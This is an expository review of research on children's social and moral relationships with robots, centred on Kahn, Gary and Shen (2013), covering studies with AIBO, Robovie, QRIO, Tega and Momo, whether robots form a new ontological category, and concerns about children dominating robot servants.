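# Kahn, Gary and Shen (2013) on children's relationships with current and near-future robots

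## The article and the evidence that children form relationships with robots

In 2013 the psychologists Peter H. Kahn Jr., Heather Gary and Solace Shen published "Children's Social Relationships With Current and Near-Future Robots" in the journal *Child Development Perspectives* (volume 7, pages 32–37). The article is about social robots, which are built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. The authors also call them "personified robots". By 2013, robot pets had been on sale for years, and researchers had tried out talking humanoid robots in a few schools and museums, but humanoids were still rare in homes.

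Kahn, Gary and Shen (2013) claim that children will form social and even moral relationships with robots, that children are coming to see robots as a new kind of thing, and that children may learn to dominate them. The three researchers also argue that developmental psychologists have to look ahead to robots that most children have not yet met. This account is based on the article's abstract and on their related work, especially the experiment that Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, including Shen, reported in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012).

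The claim about relationships comes first because the other three would have little relevance if children treated robots as appliances. It has a social part and a moral part. The moral part, which depends on the concept of moral standing, is much harder to test. In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) defines an entity as having moral standing if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. People can wrong an entity with moral standing, such as a child, whereas breaking a broom can wrong only its owner.

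The studies below concern how people relate to robots, not whether robots have moral standing. An earlier paper from Kahn's group, *Social and moral relationships with robotic others*, distinguished what robots are from how people relate to them.

### The robot dog

The early evidence comes from AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,500. AIBO could find a ball and kick it unaided, and it learned new behaviour from the way people interacted with it. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (2004), Kahn, Friedman and colleagues let 80 children, aged from just under three to just over six, play with AIBO and a plush dog of about the same size, one at a time. While the children played, an interviewer asked them questions such as "Can AIBO feel happy?", "Can AIBO be your friend?" and "Is it OK that I hit AIBO?"

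The children gave similar answers about the two toys. Averaged over the questions of each type, 66% of the children credited AIBO with mental states and 64% the plush dog. For social rapport the figures were 76% and 82%, and for moral standing 63% and 67%. The interviews alone would suggest that the children saw AIBO as another stuffed animal.

On the videotapes, the children behaved quite differently with AIBO than with the plush dog. They made 683 attempts at reciprocity with AIBO and 180 with the plush dog. These were acts to which they expected a response in kind, such as putting a ball in front of AIBO and telling it to kick. They startled at AIBO or drew back from it 143 times, but did so only once with the plush dog. They hit, squashed or threw the plush dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. They made the plush dog hop, bark and fetch 207 times but did this with AIBO only 20 times,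 presumably because AIBO moved on its own.

So these children expected AIBO to respond, which is a social expectation. The gentler handling is weaker evidence of moral concern, since a child who flinches from a machine may just be careful with it. Kahn and colleagues themselves supposed that relationships with robot pets would be "impoverished", and compared them to the feelings of someone who cries when a tow truck takes away a car after decades of use.

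Melson, Kahn and colleagues compared AIBO with a live Australian Shepherd in *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs* (2009). The 72 children, aged 7 to 15, spent more time touching the live dog and staying close to it, but according to Shen's summary, 70% of them still attributed sociality to AIBO. The share who attributed moral standing to AIBO was 76%, slightly below the 86% for the live dog. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, highlighted the finding that the children were no more willing to approve of hitting the robot than of hitting the live dog.

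That 76% is less solid than it looks, as Kahn's own group later explained. Two of the five moral questions asked whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or to destroy it once you no longer liked it. A child could say no to both for reasons unrelated to AIBO's own sake. The child might say the same about an expensive computer, because it would be a waste, or, Shen adds, might be thinking of angry parents.

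Adult owners rarely brought up morality unprompted. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman studied postings in online AIBO forums in *Hardware companions?* (2003). Their abstract gives the number of postings as 6,438, but the group's 2012 summary gives it as "over 3,000". Forum members often wrote of AIBO as having mental states (60%) or as a social being (59%), and one owner considered the dog, called Spaz, part of the family. Only 12% of the postings described AIBO as having moral standing, which was defined broadly to include rights, respect, care and blame.

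The gap between 76% and 12% arises partly because Melson's interviewers asked every child the moral questions, whereas a forum posting counted only if its writer raised the subject unprompted. The 12% is probably too low as an estimate of what owners believed, and the 76% is probably too high for the children. The field lacked a question that distinguished concern for the robot from concern for property.

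### Robovie and the closet

Kahn's group took that question from a tradition in moral psychology that goes back to Elliot Turiel. In this tradition, a judgment counts as moral only if it meets three moral-domain criteria. Suppose someone shuts a robot in a closet against its protests. To meet the criteria, a child has to call the act wrong, hold that it would be wrong even in a far-off country where people do it all the time, and give a reason that concerns harm, fairness or rights. The third criterion deals with the expensive-computer problem because it rules out reasons like "It might get scratched" while allowing ones like "It wasn't fair to him."

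In the 2012 experiment, researchers staged this scene with 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, half of them girls, from a pool of volunteers at the University of Washington. The robot was Robovie, a wheeled humanoid with two arms and a head that can turn. Takayuki Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, had developed it at a Japanese research institute.

The team used the Wizard of Oz method, in which hidden people control a robot that seems autonomous. According to Shen, two people in the next room ran Robovie's movements and speech. Kahn and colleagues said they chose this method because it let them study a robot more capable than any they could build and gave every child virtually the same session. Most of the children believed that Robovie acted by itself. When told near the end of the interview that another child had thought a person at a computer was controlling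 Robovie, 81% said that this other child was wrong.

Each session lasted about 15 minutes and followed a script designed to help the child and robot get acquainted. Robovie greeted the child by name and shook hands. It explained the corals in an aquarium, talked about its interest in the sea, and asked for help with a ball in its way. When left alone with the child, it let an awkward silence fall, then complimented the child's shoes, calling them orange when they were not. The two played the guessing game I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug.

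While Robovie was guessing in the next round, a second experimenter came in and said that it was time for the interview and that Robovie had to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was not fair, because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. At the closet door, it said it was scared of the dark and being alone. The researchers had written two kinds of moral complaint into these lines, unfairness and psychological harm. After the door closed, the first experimenter interviewed the child for about 50 minutes.

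Before the closet episode, the children behaved much as they might with a polite stranger. Nearly all shook hands with Robovie (97%) and hugged it when it asked (94%), and all of them moved the ball. More than half (58%) did not correct its mistake about the shoes. One child explained that they had only just met and that correcting Robovie might embarrass it. Some of this is compliance, since an adult was running the session and Robovie asked politely. Better evidence of a relationship is that 38% of the children started at least one exchange that was not in the script, such as asking Robovie what it liked to do.

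In the interviews, 79% of the children called Robovie intelligent and 60% said it had feelings. Most also said that Robovie could be their friend (77%) and that they might like to spend time with it if they were lonely (84%). Fewer would trust it with a secret (57%) or go to it for comfort when sad (55%). More children accepted Robovie as a friend than believed it had feelings, so some of them must have had a fairly limited kind of friendship in mind.

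Of the 90 children, 54% said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person in a similar situation and none for a broom. When the researchers counted only children who also thought the act would be wrong in another country and gave a moral reason, the share fell to 31% for Robovie and 74% for a person. Taken separately, 47% thought putting Robovie in the closet would be wrong in another country and 44% gave a moral reason, so different children often met different criteria.

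Children were more sympathetic about the I Spy game: 73% thought it was wrong to have stopped Robovie's turn, and 66% thought it would also be wrong in another country. When the interviewer read out Robovie's complaint that this was unfair and asked whether they agreed, 88% said they did, though asking the question this way makes it easy to say yes.

The drop from 54% to 31% is weak evidence of a collapse in moral concern for Robovie, because the figure for a person also dropped by 24 points. It is hard to believe that a quarter of these children saw no moral problem in shutting a human being in a closet, and Shen drew the natural conclusion that the closet was a weak stimulus. Children treat unfairness, psychological harm and physical harm as increasingly serious, and the closet scene contained no physical harm. On either measure, children showed Robovie roughly half the moral concern they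 showed a person, and much more than they showed a broom. Their concern also had limits, since most of the same children saw nothing wrong with owning or selling Robovie.

Hardly any child said anything while Robovie was protesting, a behavioural result that deserves more notice than it has had. The coders recorded a brief verbal response from 1% of the children and a longer one from 3%, while 58% looked over at the first experimenter. Silence in front of two unfamiliar adults is weak evidence of indifference, and the researchers did not stage the scene with a human victim, so nobody knows how many children would have spoken up for a person. Still, the evidence for the moral half of the claim is what children said afterwards when an adult asked them.

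Shen's dissertation repaired two of these weaknesses. Shen used a humanoid robot then on sale to families instead of one that, in Shen's words, "does not exist in reality", and had a confederate hit the robot with a book instead of putting it in the closet. Of the 120 participants, aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15, half met the robot and half met an equivalent character on a screen. By the same three criteria, most of those who met the robot judged that hitting it violated a moral obligation. They were significantly more likely to do so than those who saw the on-screen character being hit. The earlier 31% was therefore not an upper limit, and the moral response does not depend on having two people control the robot.

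A sceptic can still say that the children were pretending, much as theatregoers weep for a character without confusing the actor with the part. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued something similar in 2008. Kahn and colleagues replied that the children kept to their views through a long interview in which they had to explain themselves, and that their behaviour matched their words. They also cited an experiment by Rachel Severson, a co-author, who had asked children outright whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. By their account, the answers showed pretence about a stuffed toy but not about the robot. But Shen later wrote that pretence did not differ significantly between the robot and the other things, including the stuffed toy, and that Severson had concluded the method probably failed to measure pretence at all. The long interview is therefore a better reply to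 the sceptic than the experiment.

### Beyond a single session

A more damaging objection is that the children spent only fifteen minutes with Robovie, which is too short to form a relationship. What they said shows only that they were willing to think of a robot they had just met as a friend. Novelty could explain much of their willingness. In an early trial, two humanoid robots were placed in a Japanese primary school for two weeks, and most of the children lost interest after the first week.

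Longer trials went better. In *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School*, Kanda, Sato and colleagues (2007) placed Robovie in a classroom. At the end of the two months, it was still interacting with many of the children and "seemed to have established friendly relationships with them". Shen's summary mentions hugging, talking and playing.

The richest record comes from a nursery at the University of California, San Diego. For *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (2007), Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan brought QRIO, a 23-inch humanoid prototype, into a room of about twelve toddlers for 45 sessions over five months. Students who did not know the study's purpose watched a random sample of the videos and turned a dial up or down as the interaction seemed better or worse. Their ratings rose through the first 27 sessions. For the next 15, the researchers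 made the robot predictable, at one stage having it dance to the same song twenty times in a row, and the ratings fell steeply. The researchers restored the robot's full range of behaviour for the last three sessions, and the ratings recovered.

A more objective measure was where the toddlers touched QRIO. At first this was unrelated to where they touched each other, but by the last session the two patterns matched almost perfectly, and they touched the arms and hands most. The children often treated a similar-looking inanimate toy robot roughly, but never QRIO. When QRIO's battery ran down and it lay on the floor, they put a blanket over it and said "night-night".

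Two facts qualify this. A human operator sent QRIO a simple instruction about once every two minutes, though Tanaka and colleagues judged that this did little more than vary its idle movements and keep it from bumping into things. The teachers also taught the children to be careful with QRIO, against the researchers' advice, so the children learned some of their gentleness from adults, as toddlers often do when they meet a new baby or a cat.

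Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Young Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots*, studied a fully autonomous robot called Tega. Over two months, 44 children in three Boston-area schools, nearly all five or six years old, had seven storytelling sessions with it. The children rated closeness by pointing to one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped more and more. Tega averaged 4.55 after the first session and 5.10 after the last, compared with 4.82 and 5.03 for a best friend. A film villain scored below 2 both times, so the children were not simply choosing the circles that overlapped most.

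These ratings are still hard to take at face value, because a robot that a child has met once should not rate so close to a best friend, and the later rise was not statistically significant. Self-disclosure is better evidence. The children told Tega an average of 1.57 pieces of information about themselves at the end, up from 1.11 at the beginning. Over the same period, they became less sure that Tega really liked them. One would not expect this combination if novelty or politeness explained everything.

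The broadest survey is van Straten, Peter and Kühne's *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (2019), which they undertook partly because the 2013 article had covered only some of the research. From 1,865 records they selected 86 studies, published between 2004 and 2017, of typically developing children who had interacted with robots that were humanlike in some respect. They looked for trust and for closeness, meaning a feeling of connectedness that could grow into friendship. Children appeared to feel closer to robots than to objects, but less close than to people. They enjoyed playing with a robot more than playing alone, but less than playing with a friend. They felt closer to robots that responded to them, and to robots in the role of a younger, less capable creature. Van Straten and colleagues concluded that children are likely to form social relationships with robots, which agrees with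 the social part of Kahn, Gary and Shen's claim.

They criticized the quality of the evidence. Half of the studies had 27 participants or fewer, and all 86 relied on whichever children were easy to recruit. In 53, a hidden operator controlled the robot at least part of the time. Sixty were cross-sectional, and those that followed children over time often covered only a few meetings, too few for the novelty to wear off. Researchers also disagreed about what they were measuring. One study counted smiling as engagement, another as enjoyment and a third as a sense of the robot's social presence. In many studies, the ratings clustered at the top of the scale. The researchers tended to interpret this as real enthusiasm, but the children may have been trying to please them.

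The review also did not cover moral standing. Tanaka's toddlers were too young to be interviewed about right and wrong, and Kory Westlund asked about friendship. The best evidence that children think a robot can be wronged still comes from the Robovie study and Shen's, in which each child met the robot once. A child who has lived with a robot for a year might feel more strongly that it can be wronged, or might have stopped thinking about it.

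Long-term studies have remained scarce. Ahtinen and Kaipainen (2020), in *Learning and Teaching Experiences with a Persuasive Social Robot in Primary School*, ran a four-month study and noted that such work was still rare. *Do Robotic Tutors Compromise the Social-Emotional Development of Children?* (2022) called it "still unclear" what kind of relationships children form with robots. Long-term studies of the youngest children are even scarcer. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants and toddlers*, a 2024 review, found 29 studies, only one of which had observed children with a robot over a long period.

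## Whether children see robots as a new kind of thing

People sort things into a few very broad kinds, such as living things and artifacts, which psychologists call ontological categories. Knowing that a dog is a living thing, for example, lets people guess that it eats and feels pain. The new ontological category hypothesis is that children are coming to put robots in a category of their own, distinct from humans, animals and artifacts.

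Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, trace the idea to a 2004 paper from Kahn's group. Kahn, Gary, Shen and several colleagues named it in a two-page conference paper, *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), and extended it to other "embodied personified" computer systems. Kahn, Gary and Shen presented the claim to developmental psychologists in the 2013 article, and Kahn and Shen returned to it in a book chapter, *NOC NOC, Who’s There?* (2017).

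Shen links the hypothesis to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct knowledge by interacting with things and people, rather than being born with it or finding it ready-made in the world. A child who grows up with dogs, siblings and spoons builds concepts that suit them. If the child also grows up with a robot that talks back but never eats, none of those concepts will fit it well, and the child should build a new one.

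In the Robovie paper, Kahn and colleagues compared robots to the colour orange. Asked whether an orange object is red or yellow, you might say that it is neither and both, because mixing the two has produced something new. They called this answer "highly speculative", and the comparison assumes that robots are a new kind of thing, which is the point at issue. People agree about orange, have a word for it and recognize it from one day to the next. Someone may also refuse to say whether a car is red or yellow because they saw it at dusk and are unsure of its colour.

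The hypothesis holds only if children mean what they say about robots, what they say fits none of their existing categories, and the pattern is stable enough across children and ages to count as a concept rather than indecision.

### Whether children mean what they say

Herbert Clark objects that people only play along with robots. On his account, as Severson and Carlson describe it, a person who talks to a machine makes a remark on one level and on another joins in a pretence that the remark is true. The person is aware of both levels, like children who play shop with pebbles and know that the pebbles are not money.

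The psychologist Clifford Nass instead attributed such behaviour to mindless habit. In his experiments, adults gave politer feedback to a computer that asked for it directly and responded better to computers that flattered them, though the same adults said it was inappropriate to treat computers as human. On either account, we cannot tell what someone believes about a machine from their social behaviour towards it. Unlike Nass's adults, however, many of the children in Kahn's studies also said that the robot had feelings.

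One of Kahn and colleagues' replies to Clark, that the children's words matched their behaviour, is weak because a child committed to a game would match the two as well. Kahn and colleagues nearly conceded this with their example of a minister who preaches God's love every Sunday while privately doubting it. Their reply about the long interview is stronger, because the player Clark describes knows that it is a game and can step out of it when an adult asks a serious question.

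Severson's experiment is the weakest reply. The 52 children, aged 7 and 10, answered questions about the robot dinosaur Pleo and about a dog, a stuffed animal, a tree and a computer. The stuffed animal served as a check on the method, because children often pretend with stuffed animals.

The 2012 paper reported such pretence. Shen, who co-wrote it, later reported that the children had credited the stuffed animal with very few qualities to begin with. They therefore had little pretence to admit to. Shen's account is more believable because it is more detailed and less convenient for the hypothesis. Shen still takes the result to mean that the children reported their real beliefs about all five. They may have, but finding no pretence about a stuffed animal does not rule it out for a robot.

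Severson and Carlson have a better argument about control. A child who pretends that a doll is a pirate invents the pirate and can change it at will, whereas a robot comes with its personality built in. They admit that Batman does too and that children pretend with him, but typically by playing Batman themselves. The argument might not apply to a robot that a child had helped to build.

The children's ages also suggest that they were not pretending. Severson and Carlson cite figures in which about a third of 9-year-olds report having an imaginary companion, but only 9% of 12-year-olds do. If the same kind of pretence explained the answers about Robovie, far fewer 12-year-olds than 9-year-olds should have said that it had feelings. Instead, Kahn and colleagues found that 67% of the 9-year-olds and 70% of the 12-year-olds said so. This evidence is indirect, since there are other forms of pretence,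 but it is probably worth more than Severson's question.

### Answers that fit no existing category

By the age of three, children say that animals can have feelings and artifacts cannot, but robots don't fit this rule. According to Kahn and colleagues, Jipson and Gelman (2007) found that 4- and 5-year-olds rarely gave a robot dog biological properties but did give it psychological and perceptual abilities. Shen notes as a weakness of that study that the children saw the robot only in pictures or videos.

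Children who had met a robot also credited it with psychological properties more often than biological ones. In Severson's study, an average of 60% of children credited Pleo with psychological properties across the questions of that type, and 6% credited it with biological ones. Severson and Carlson report that 74% of the 7- to 15-year-olds who met the robot dog AIBO said it could have feelings, while 21% said it was alive.

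When Kahn and colleagues asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% would not commit to either answer, saying that it was in between or fit neither description. One called it "half living, half not". The orange comparison rests on this minority, and some of these children may simply have been unsure.

Sixty percent of the children said that Robovie had feelings, but only 14% called it living. So at least 46% attributed feelings to Robovie without calling it living, a combination that fits neither an ordinary animal nor an ordinary artifact.

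Children also give mixed answers about things other than robots, though. The preschoolers who played with AIBO and a plush dog attributed mental states to the two about equally often. Robots reliably fall between animals and ordinary objects only in studies of older children, from about the age of seven.

Mixed answers do not require a new category either. In *Extraordinary entities*, Weisman proposes that people trying to make sense of anything must ask what kind of thing it is and which causal forces act on it. On this account, a child could class Robovie as a machine and still explain its behaviour by what it wants and feels. The child would be combining two familiar ways of thinking that usually go with different kinds of thing. Weisman calls robots extraordinary but not exceptional, because people must ask the same two questions about them as about everything else.

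This explains the children who said "not alive, but it has feelings" at least as well as a new category does, and it assumes less. It does not explain the 38% as well, since they balked at the question of kind itself. Weisman also expects the answers to the two questions to influence each other over time, in individuals and in whole cultures. So even if today's mixture is not a new category, it could become one.

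### Whether the pattern is stable

Shen's 2015 experiment is the most detailed test of how children classify a robot relative to other things. The robot was RoboMe, a toy about 12 inches tall with an iPhone for a head, which Shen introduced as Momo. Half of the 120 children met the whole robot, and the other half met only the phone on a stand, running the same program with the same face and voice.

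Each child spent about eight minutes with Momo. It introduced itself, shook hands, talked about its hobbies, danced to music, told a joke and returned a compliment. The on-screen version left out the handshake and the dance moves. The child could then talk to Momo freely. These exchanges often failed, and Shen made sure that every child saw at least two failures.

Then an assistant came in to fetch a book and asked Momo, "How are you?" Momo was not programmed for the question, so it gave its answer to "How old are you?" The assistant tried five times, said this was frustrating, hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed, went blank and reported that it had lost some data.

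In the interview, Shen asked whether it was all right to have hit Momo, and whether it would be all right to hit a person, a pet or a basic phone in a similar situation. All the younger children, aged 8 to 9, said that hitting Momo was not all right. The moral-domain criteria matter because 70% of those who had met the robot also objected to hitting the phone, but only one of them gave an answer about the phone that met all three criteria.

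By those criteria, 93% of the children aged 8–9 and 43% of those aged 14–15 judged that hitting the robot violated a moral obligation to it. For the on-screen version, 47% and 17% did. Shen also asked whether people may own, sell or experiment on each of the four. The table gives the percentages among the children who met the robot, with ages 8–9 before the slash and ages 14–15 after.

| Judgment | Robot | Pet | Phone | Human |
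|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting it violates a moral obligation | 93 / 43 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 | 100 / 97 |
| Not all right to own and sell it | 7 / 0 | 3 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| It has a right not to be owned and sold | 7 / 3 | 10 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 97 |
| Not all right to experiment on it | 55 / 3 | 90 / 67 | 10 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| It has a right not to be experimented on | 69 / 3 | 93 / 70 | 7 / 0 | 100 / 100 |

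The younger children viewed the robot much as they viewed a pet, with a significant difference only on whether it was all right to experiment on it. The adolescents' view of the robot largely resembled their view of a phone and differed significantly only on hitting. These similarities are rougher than they seem. Hardly anyone objected to owning a pet, a robot or a phone, so the two ownership questions do not show whether children see the three differently. With only 30 children in each group, the gap between 69% and 93% on the right not to be experimented on was not significant.

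At face value, the results fit the hypothesis poorly. If 8-year-olds give a robot roughly the moral standing of a pet, and 14-year-olds give it little more than that of a phone, both groups may be using a category they already have. Shen, however, reads the adolescents' answers as the clearest sign of a new category, something that people should not hit but that has no rights. This combination is unusual and fits neither a pet nor a phone. But at most 13 of the 30 adolescents who met the robot can have held this view, because only 13 judged that hitting Momo violated an obligation to it.

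The children in the Robovie study were similarly divided. Kahn and colleagues grouped all 90 by their overall pattern of answers. Twenty-nine gave Robovie high scores as a mental, social and moral being, and 28 gave it high mental and social scores but only moderate moral ones. Another 25, 14 of them 15-year-olds, gave it moderate to low scores on everything, and the remaining eight gave it high scores only as a moral being. The children therefore disagreed about whether the robot had a mind as well as about its moral standing. Disagreement about moral standing alone would not matter much, since adults disagree about what they owe to animals without doubting that animals are a kind.

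Small changes to the robot greatly changed the children's answers. The body alone raised the figure for younger children from 47% to 93%, although few of their reasons concerned physical damage. Shen found that excluding those reasons left the percentages for the robot unchanged. Most children who objected on moral grounds talked about the robot's feelings, so they apparently thought a robot with a body was more capable of having its feelings hurt.

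Shen also describes a 2008 experiment by Nathan Freier in which a researcher called an on-screen character stupid for a bad move at tic-tac-toe. Among 8- and 9-year-olds, 90% judged the insult a moral violation when the character protested, compared with 47% when it did not. Freier did not require a moral reason, so his percentages are not comparable with Shen's, but a few scripted lines made a very large difference. If children had a settled idea of what such characters are, their judgments should depend less on what one character says.

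The best evidence that some children are building a new concept is the reasons they gave. Shen uses the term "artificial emotion" for the idea that a machine has or displays emotions because someone programmed it to, and that these emotions still deserve moral consideration. Some children were tentative, such as a 14-year-old who doubted that Momo had real feelings but thought it had reacted as if it did. Another argued that if code makes robots feel sad, "then they are still sad". A 15-year-old granted that programmed feelings are not quite like ours, but concluded that being mean to Momo would still make it sad.

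Of the children who judged that hitting the robot violated an obligation, 10 of the 28 younger ones and 7 of the 13 adolescents reasoned in this way. No child did so about the human, the pet or the phone. This reasoning is hard to dismiss as pretence, because the children brought up the programming themselves and then argued that it did not settle the matter. It also fits one kind of evidence that Severson and Carlson had said was needed to support the hypothesis, that children see robots as working like living things but being built differently.

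The numbers are small, however, and Shen identified this kind of reason from the same interviews in which the study then counted it. Shen accepted it as a moral reason, along with plain statements that Momo had emotions. Without these two kinds of reason, the figures for the robot fall from 93% to 77% among the younger children and from 43% to 30% among the adolescents. Researchers would have to look for artificial emotion in a new group of children to know how common it is.

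### Robots among other machines

Shen compared the robot with only one ordinary machine, a phone that could not talk. Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022), in *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations*, showed 143 American children, aged 7 to 11, pictures of nine kinds of thing, including humans, cats, humanoid robots, desktop computers, smartphones and voice assistants such as Alexa. The children ticked the ones they thought were alive, the ones they thought could learn, the ones they thought could feel happy or sad, and so on, with five items each for biology, intelligence and psychology.

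| Average number of items ticked, out of five | Biology | Intelligence | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.83 |
| Cats | 3.32 | 1.07 | 2.48 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Voice assistants | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Desktop computers | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.46 |
| Smartphones | 0.32 | 2.48 | 0.62 |

Robots did not differ significantly from computers in their intelligence score or from voice assistants in their psychology score. If these children had a category for things that are intelligent but not alive, it also included desktop computers. That is a much less striking claim than the one Kahn's group made about robots, because a desktop computer is not a personified system, although a voice assistant might be.

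Festerling and colleagues consider their results compatible with the hypothesis. The children separated intelligence from life and feeling when they judged machines, and the researchers see no reason to assume that children must eventually settle on one correct view. They also cite an experiment by van Straten and others, in which children kept placing a robot between humans and computers even after learning that it lacked human psychological capacities. This suggests that the in-between answers are not just a mistake that a short explanation can correct.

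The survey has serious limits. The children saw pictures rather than meeting a robot, which may be why they credited robots with much less feeling than the children who met Robovie did. The researchers recruited families through an online marketplace for paid tasks and discarded 137 of 280 responses as unreliable. Even in the remaining responses, the children ticked fewer than four of the five biological items (being alive, growing, eating, moving and dying of old age) for humans, although all five apply. Such noisy answers could hide real differences in how children see robots and computers.

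If children build their concepts through interaction, those who have more contact with voice assistants should classify talking machines differently from those who have less. Festerling and colleagues also tested this, and found that contact explained about 3% of the variation in how much psychology children attributed to technology and had no significant relation to their answers about biology or intelligence. Shen likewise found that previous experience with smartphones, robots or computers did not predict whether a child thought hitting Momo was wrong. In an earlier study of 60 children aged 4 to 7, however, Bernstein and Crowley (2008) found that those with more experience of robots were less likely to call a robot alive and more likely to call it intelligent in a way of its own. Owning a voice assistant is a crude measure of interaction, and few of these children can have lived with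 anything like Robovie. Still, the two larger studies found little sign that children who deal with machines more think about them differently.

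## Whether children will treat robots as servants, and what that would do to them

Kahn, Gary and Shen (2013) worry about how children will treat a robot that seems to be both a companion and a possession. They argue that a child may learn to dominate it and settle into a master–servant relationship, in which the child commands and the robot always obeys. They think this could harm the child's development, even as robots benefit children in other ways. As examples of these benefits, Shen cites a two-week trial in which Japanese schoolchildren improved their English and a study in which a humanoid robot helped children manage pain and anxiety during medical procedures.

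Kahn and colleagues described such a relationship at the end of the 2012 Robovie paper. They imagine a humanoid robot that looks after an 8-year-old boy every day after school. The boy considers it one of his best friends. He tells it to bring him a glass of water, then to play cards, then to play the game he wants, and it obeys at once each time. Another child would sooner or later refuse or demand a turn. Psychologists in the tradition of Piaget and Turiel regard this "tug and tussle" between peers as a central mechanism of moral development, and the boy doesn't experience it with his robot.

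The worry is justified only if children see a robot as both companion and property, they use that position to dominate it, and the habit affects how they treat people or how they develop. There is less evidence for each of these conditions than for the one before it.

### Friend and property

Few of the 90 children who met Robovie thought a person could not own it (14%) or sell it (11%). Fewer than half thought it should be paid for teaching people about oceans all day (42%) or allowed to vote in US presidential elections (33%). Yet 77% said it could be their friend, so at least 63% accepted it as a possible friend without denying that a person could own it.

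Owning something is not the same as dominating it, though. Hardly any of the children in Shen's experiment objected to owning a pet, and all of them thought it wrong to hit one. Kahn and colleagues based the questions about pay and voting on the position of prisoners, who lose these rights but keep the right not to be tortured. A child could deny Robovie a vote and still think that nobody should mistreat it. The answers about voting may also reflect children's understanding of elections more than their views of robots, since 53% of the 9-year-olds would have given Robovie a vote, compared with 20% of the 15-year-olds.

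The researchers also wanted to know whether children thought robots mattered apart from their usefulness to people. They borrowed a method that Severson and Kahn had developed in a study of how farm workers' children reason about morality and the environment. The interviewer asked each child to imagine that aliens come to an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie. The aliens put Robovie in a warehouse for a few years while they think about what to do with it. Then they make it their personal maid and worker, and later they sell it to other aliens on their home planet. In an alternative ending, they crush it and recycle the material.

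The story has no people in it, so a child cannot object that Robovie's owner would lose an expensive machine. Most children still objected to each scenario: 72% to the warehouse, 72% to making Robovie a servant, 63% to the sale and 79% to the crusher. Among the 15-year-olds, 57% thought it was wrong to make Robovie a servant, compared with 83% of the 9-year-olds.

Only 11% of the children said that a person could not sell Robovie, but 63% said it was not all right for aliens to do so. Perhaps children grant people a privilege over robots that they would deny to anyone else, which is close to how a master thinks. The difference might also come from the wording, because children could take "Can a person sell Robovie?" as a question about what is possible or legal, whereas the interviewer asked whether the aliens' sale was "all right". The aliens had also taken a robot that was not theirs, and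 a story about invaders could encourage children to side with the victim. Most children can evidently see something wrong in a robot's servitude, but they might not see it when a robot fetches water for them.

### How children treat robots

Preschoolers who played with AIBO, a robot dog, were gentler with it than with a stuffed dog. Mistreatment made up 3% of the acts Kahn and colleagues recorded towards AIBO and 18% of those towards the stuffed dog. The children were about equally affectionate to both (294 acts and 310). But an adult was in the room, many children were wary of AIBO, and throwing a plush toy is a normal way to play with it.

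Some children behave much worse toward robots when no adult is in charge. Researchers sent a remotely operated Robovie 2 on patrol through a shopping complex in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, it politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and turned round if they refused. Children blocked its path on purpose, particularly when in unsupervised groups. Some insulted the robot, and a few kicked or punched it. The researchers eventually programmed it to predict when children were likely to abuse it and to escape beforehand, which reduced incidents.

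In a follow-up, researchers interviewed 23 children, aged 5 to 9, who had seriously abused a robot in a shopping mall. Most had been curious about how it would react or had enjoyed abusing it, and most considered it human-like. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing. Because the researchers chose children who had behaved badly, the interviews don't show how common such behaviour is. They do suggest that a child who sees a robot as human-like won't necessarily be kind to it, since part of the fun of tormenting something is getting a reaction.

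How the robot moves also seems to matter. Heather Gary, who co-wrote the 2013 article, studied this with Nadia Chernyak. *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior* (Chernyak and Gary, 2014) reported that children showed more moral regard and more helpful behaviour towards a robot dog when it moved autonomously. The two published a further comparison of an autonomous and a controlled robot dog in 2016. If children respond to humanoids in the same way, a robot that acts only on command might receive less consideration just because it is obedient.

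Children can also be quite deferential. Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, had 22 children from a Paris school design a bead necklace with a small humanoid robot. The child chose a bead and the robot, which a hidden experimenter controlled, looked happy or sad about it. The children were free to ignore this, but in 124 of the 132 trials in which the robot looked sad, they swapped the bead. They gave up very little by doing so, and they had been told that the necklace was a joint project, so one can infer little about how a child would act when he or she badly wants to choose the next game. Still, one would expect the opposite result if children were inclined to dominate robots from the start.

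None of these children had a robot that carried out their orders. The ones in the mall wanted the robot to react rather than to serve them, and cruelty to a stranger's robot differs from ordering one's own around. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are closer to robot servants, because children have been giving them orders for years.

### Carry-over to people

In the 2012 paper, Kahn and colleagues had no direct evidence that how children treat robots affects how they treat people, and argued instead by analogy with violent television and video games. They wrote that since those simpler technologies had been found to have harmful effects, it was "a lot to hope for" that mistreating robots would have none. They cited a study by Bartholow, Bushman and Sestir (2006) that used behaviour and brain responses to investigate whether habitual players of violent games become desensitized to violence.

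The analogy with violent games was never very strong. Psychologists still disagree about whether such games make players more aggressive, and those who find an effect generally find a small one. Even a large effect would be more relevant to children who kick robots than to the boy with the glass of water, who hurts nobody. The fear is that he will come to expect other people to do as he says, and becoming used to violence is a poor model for that.

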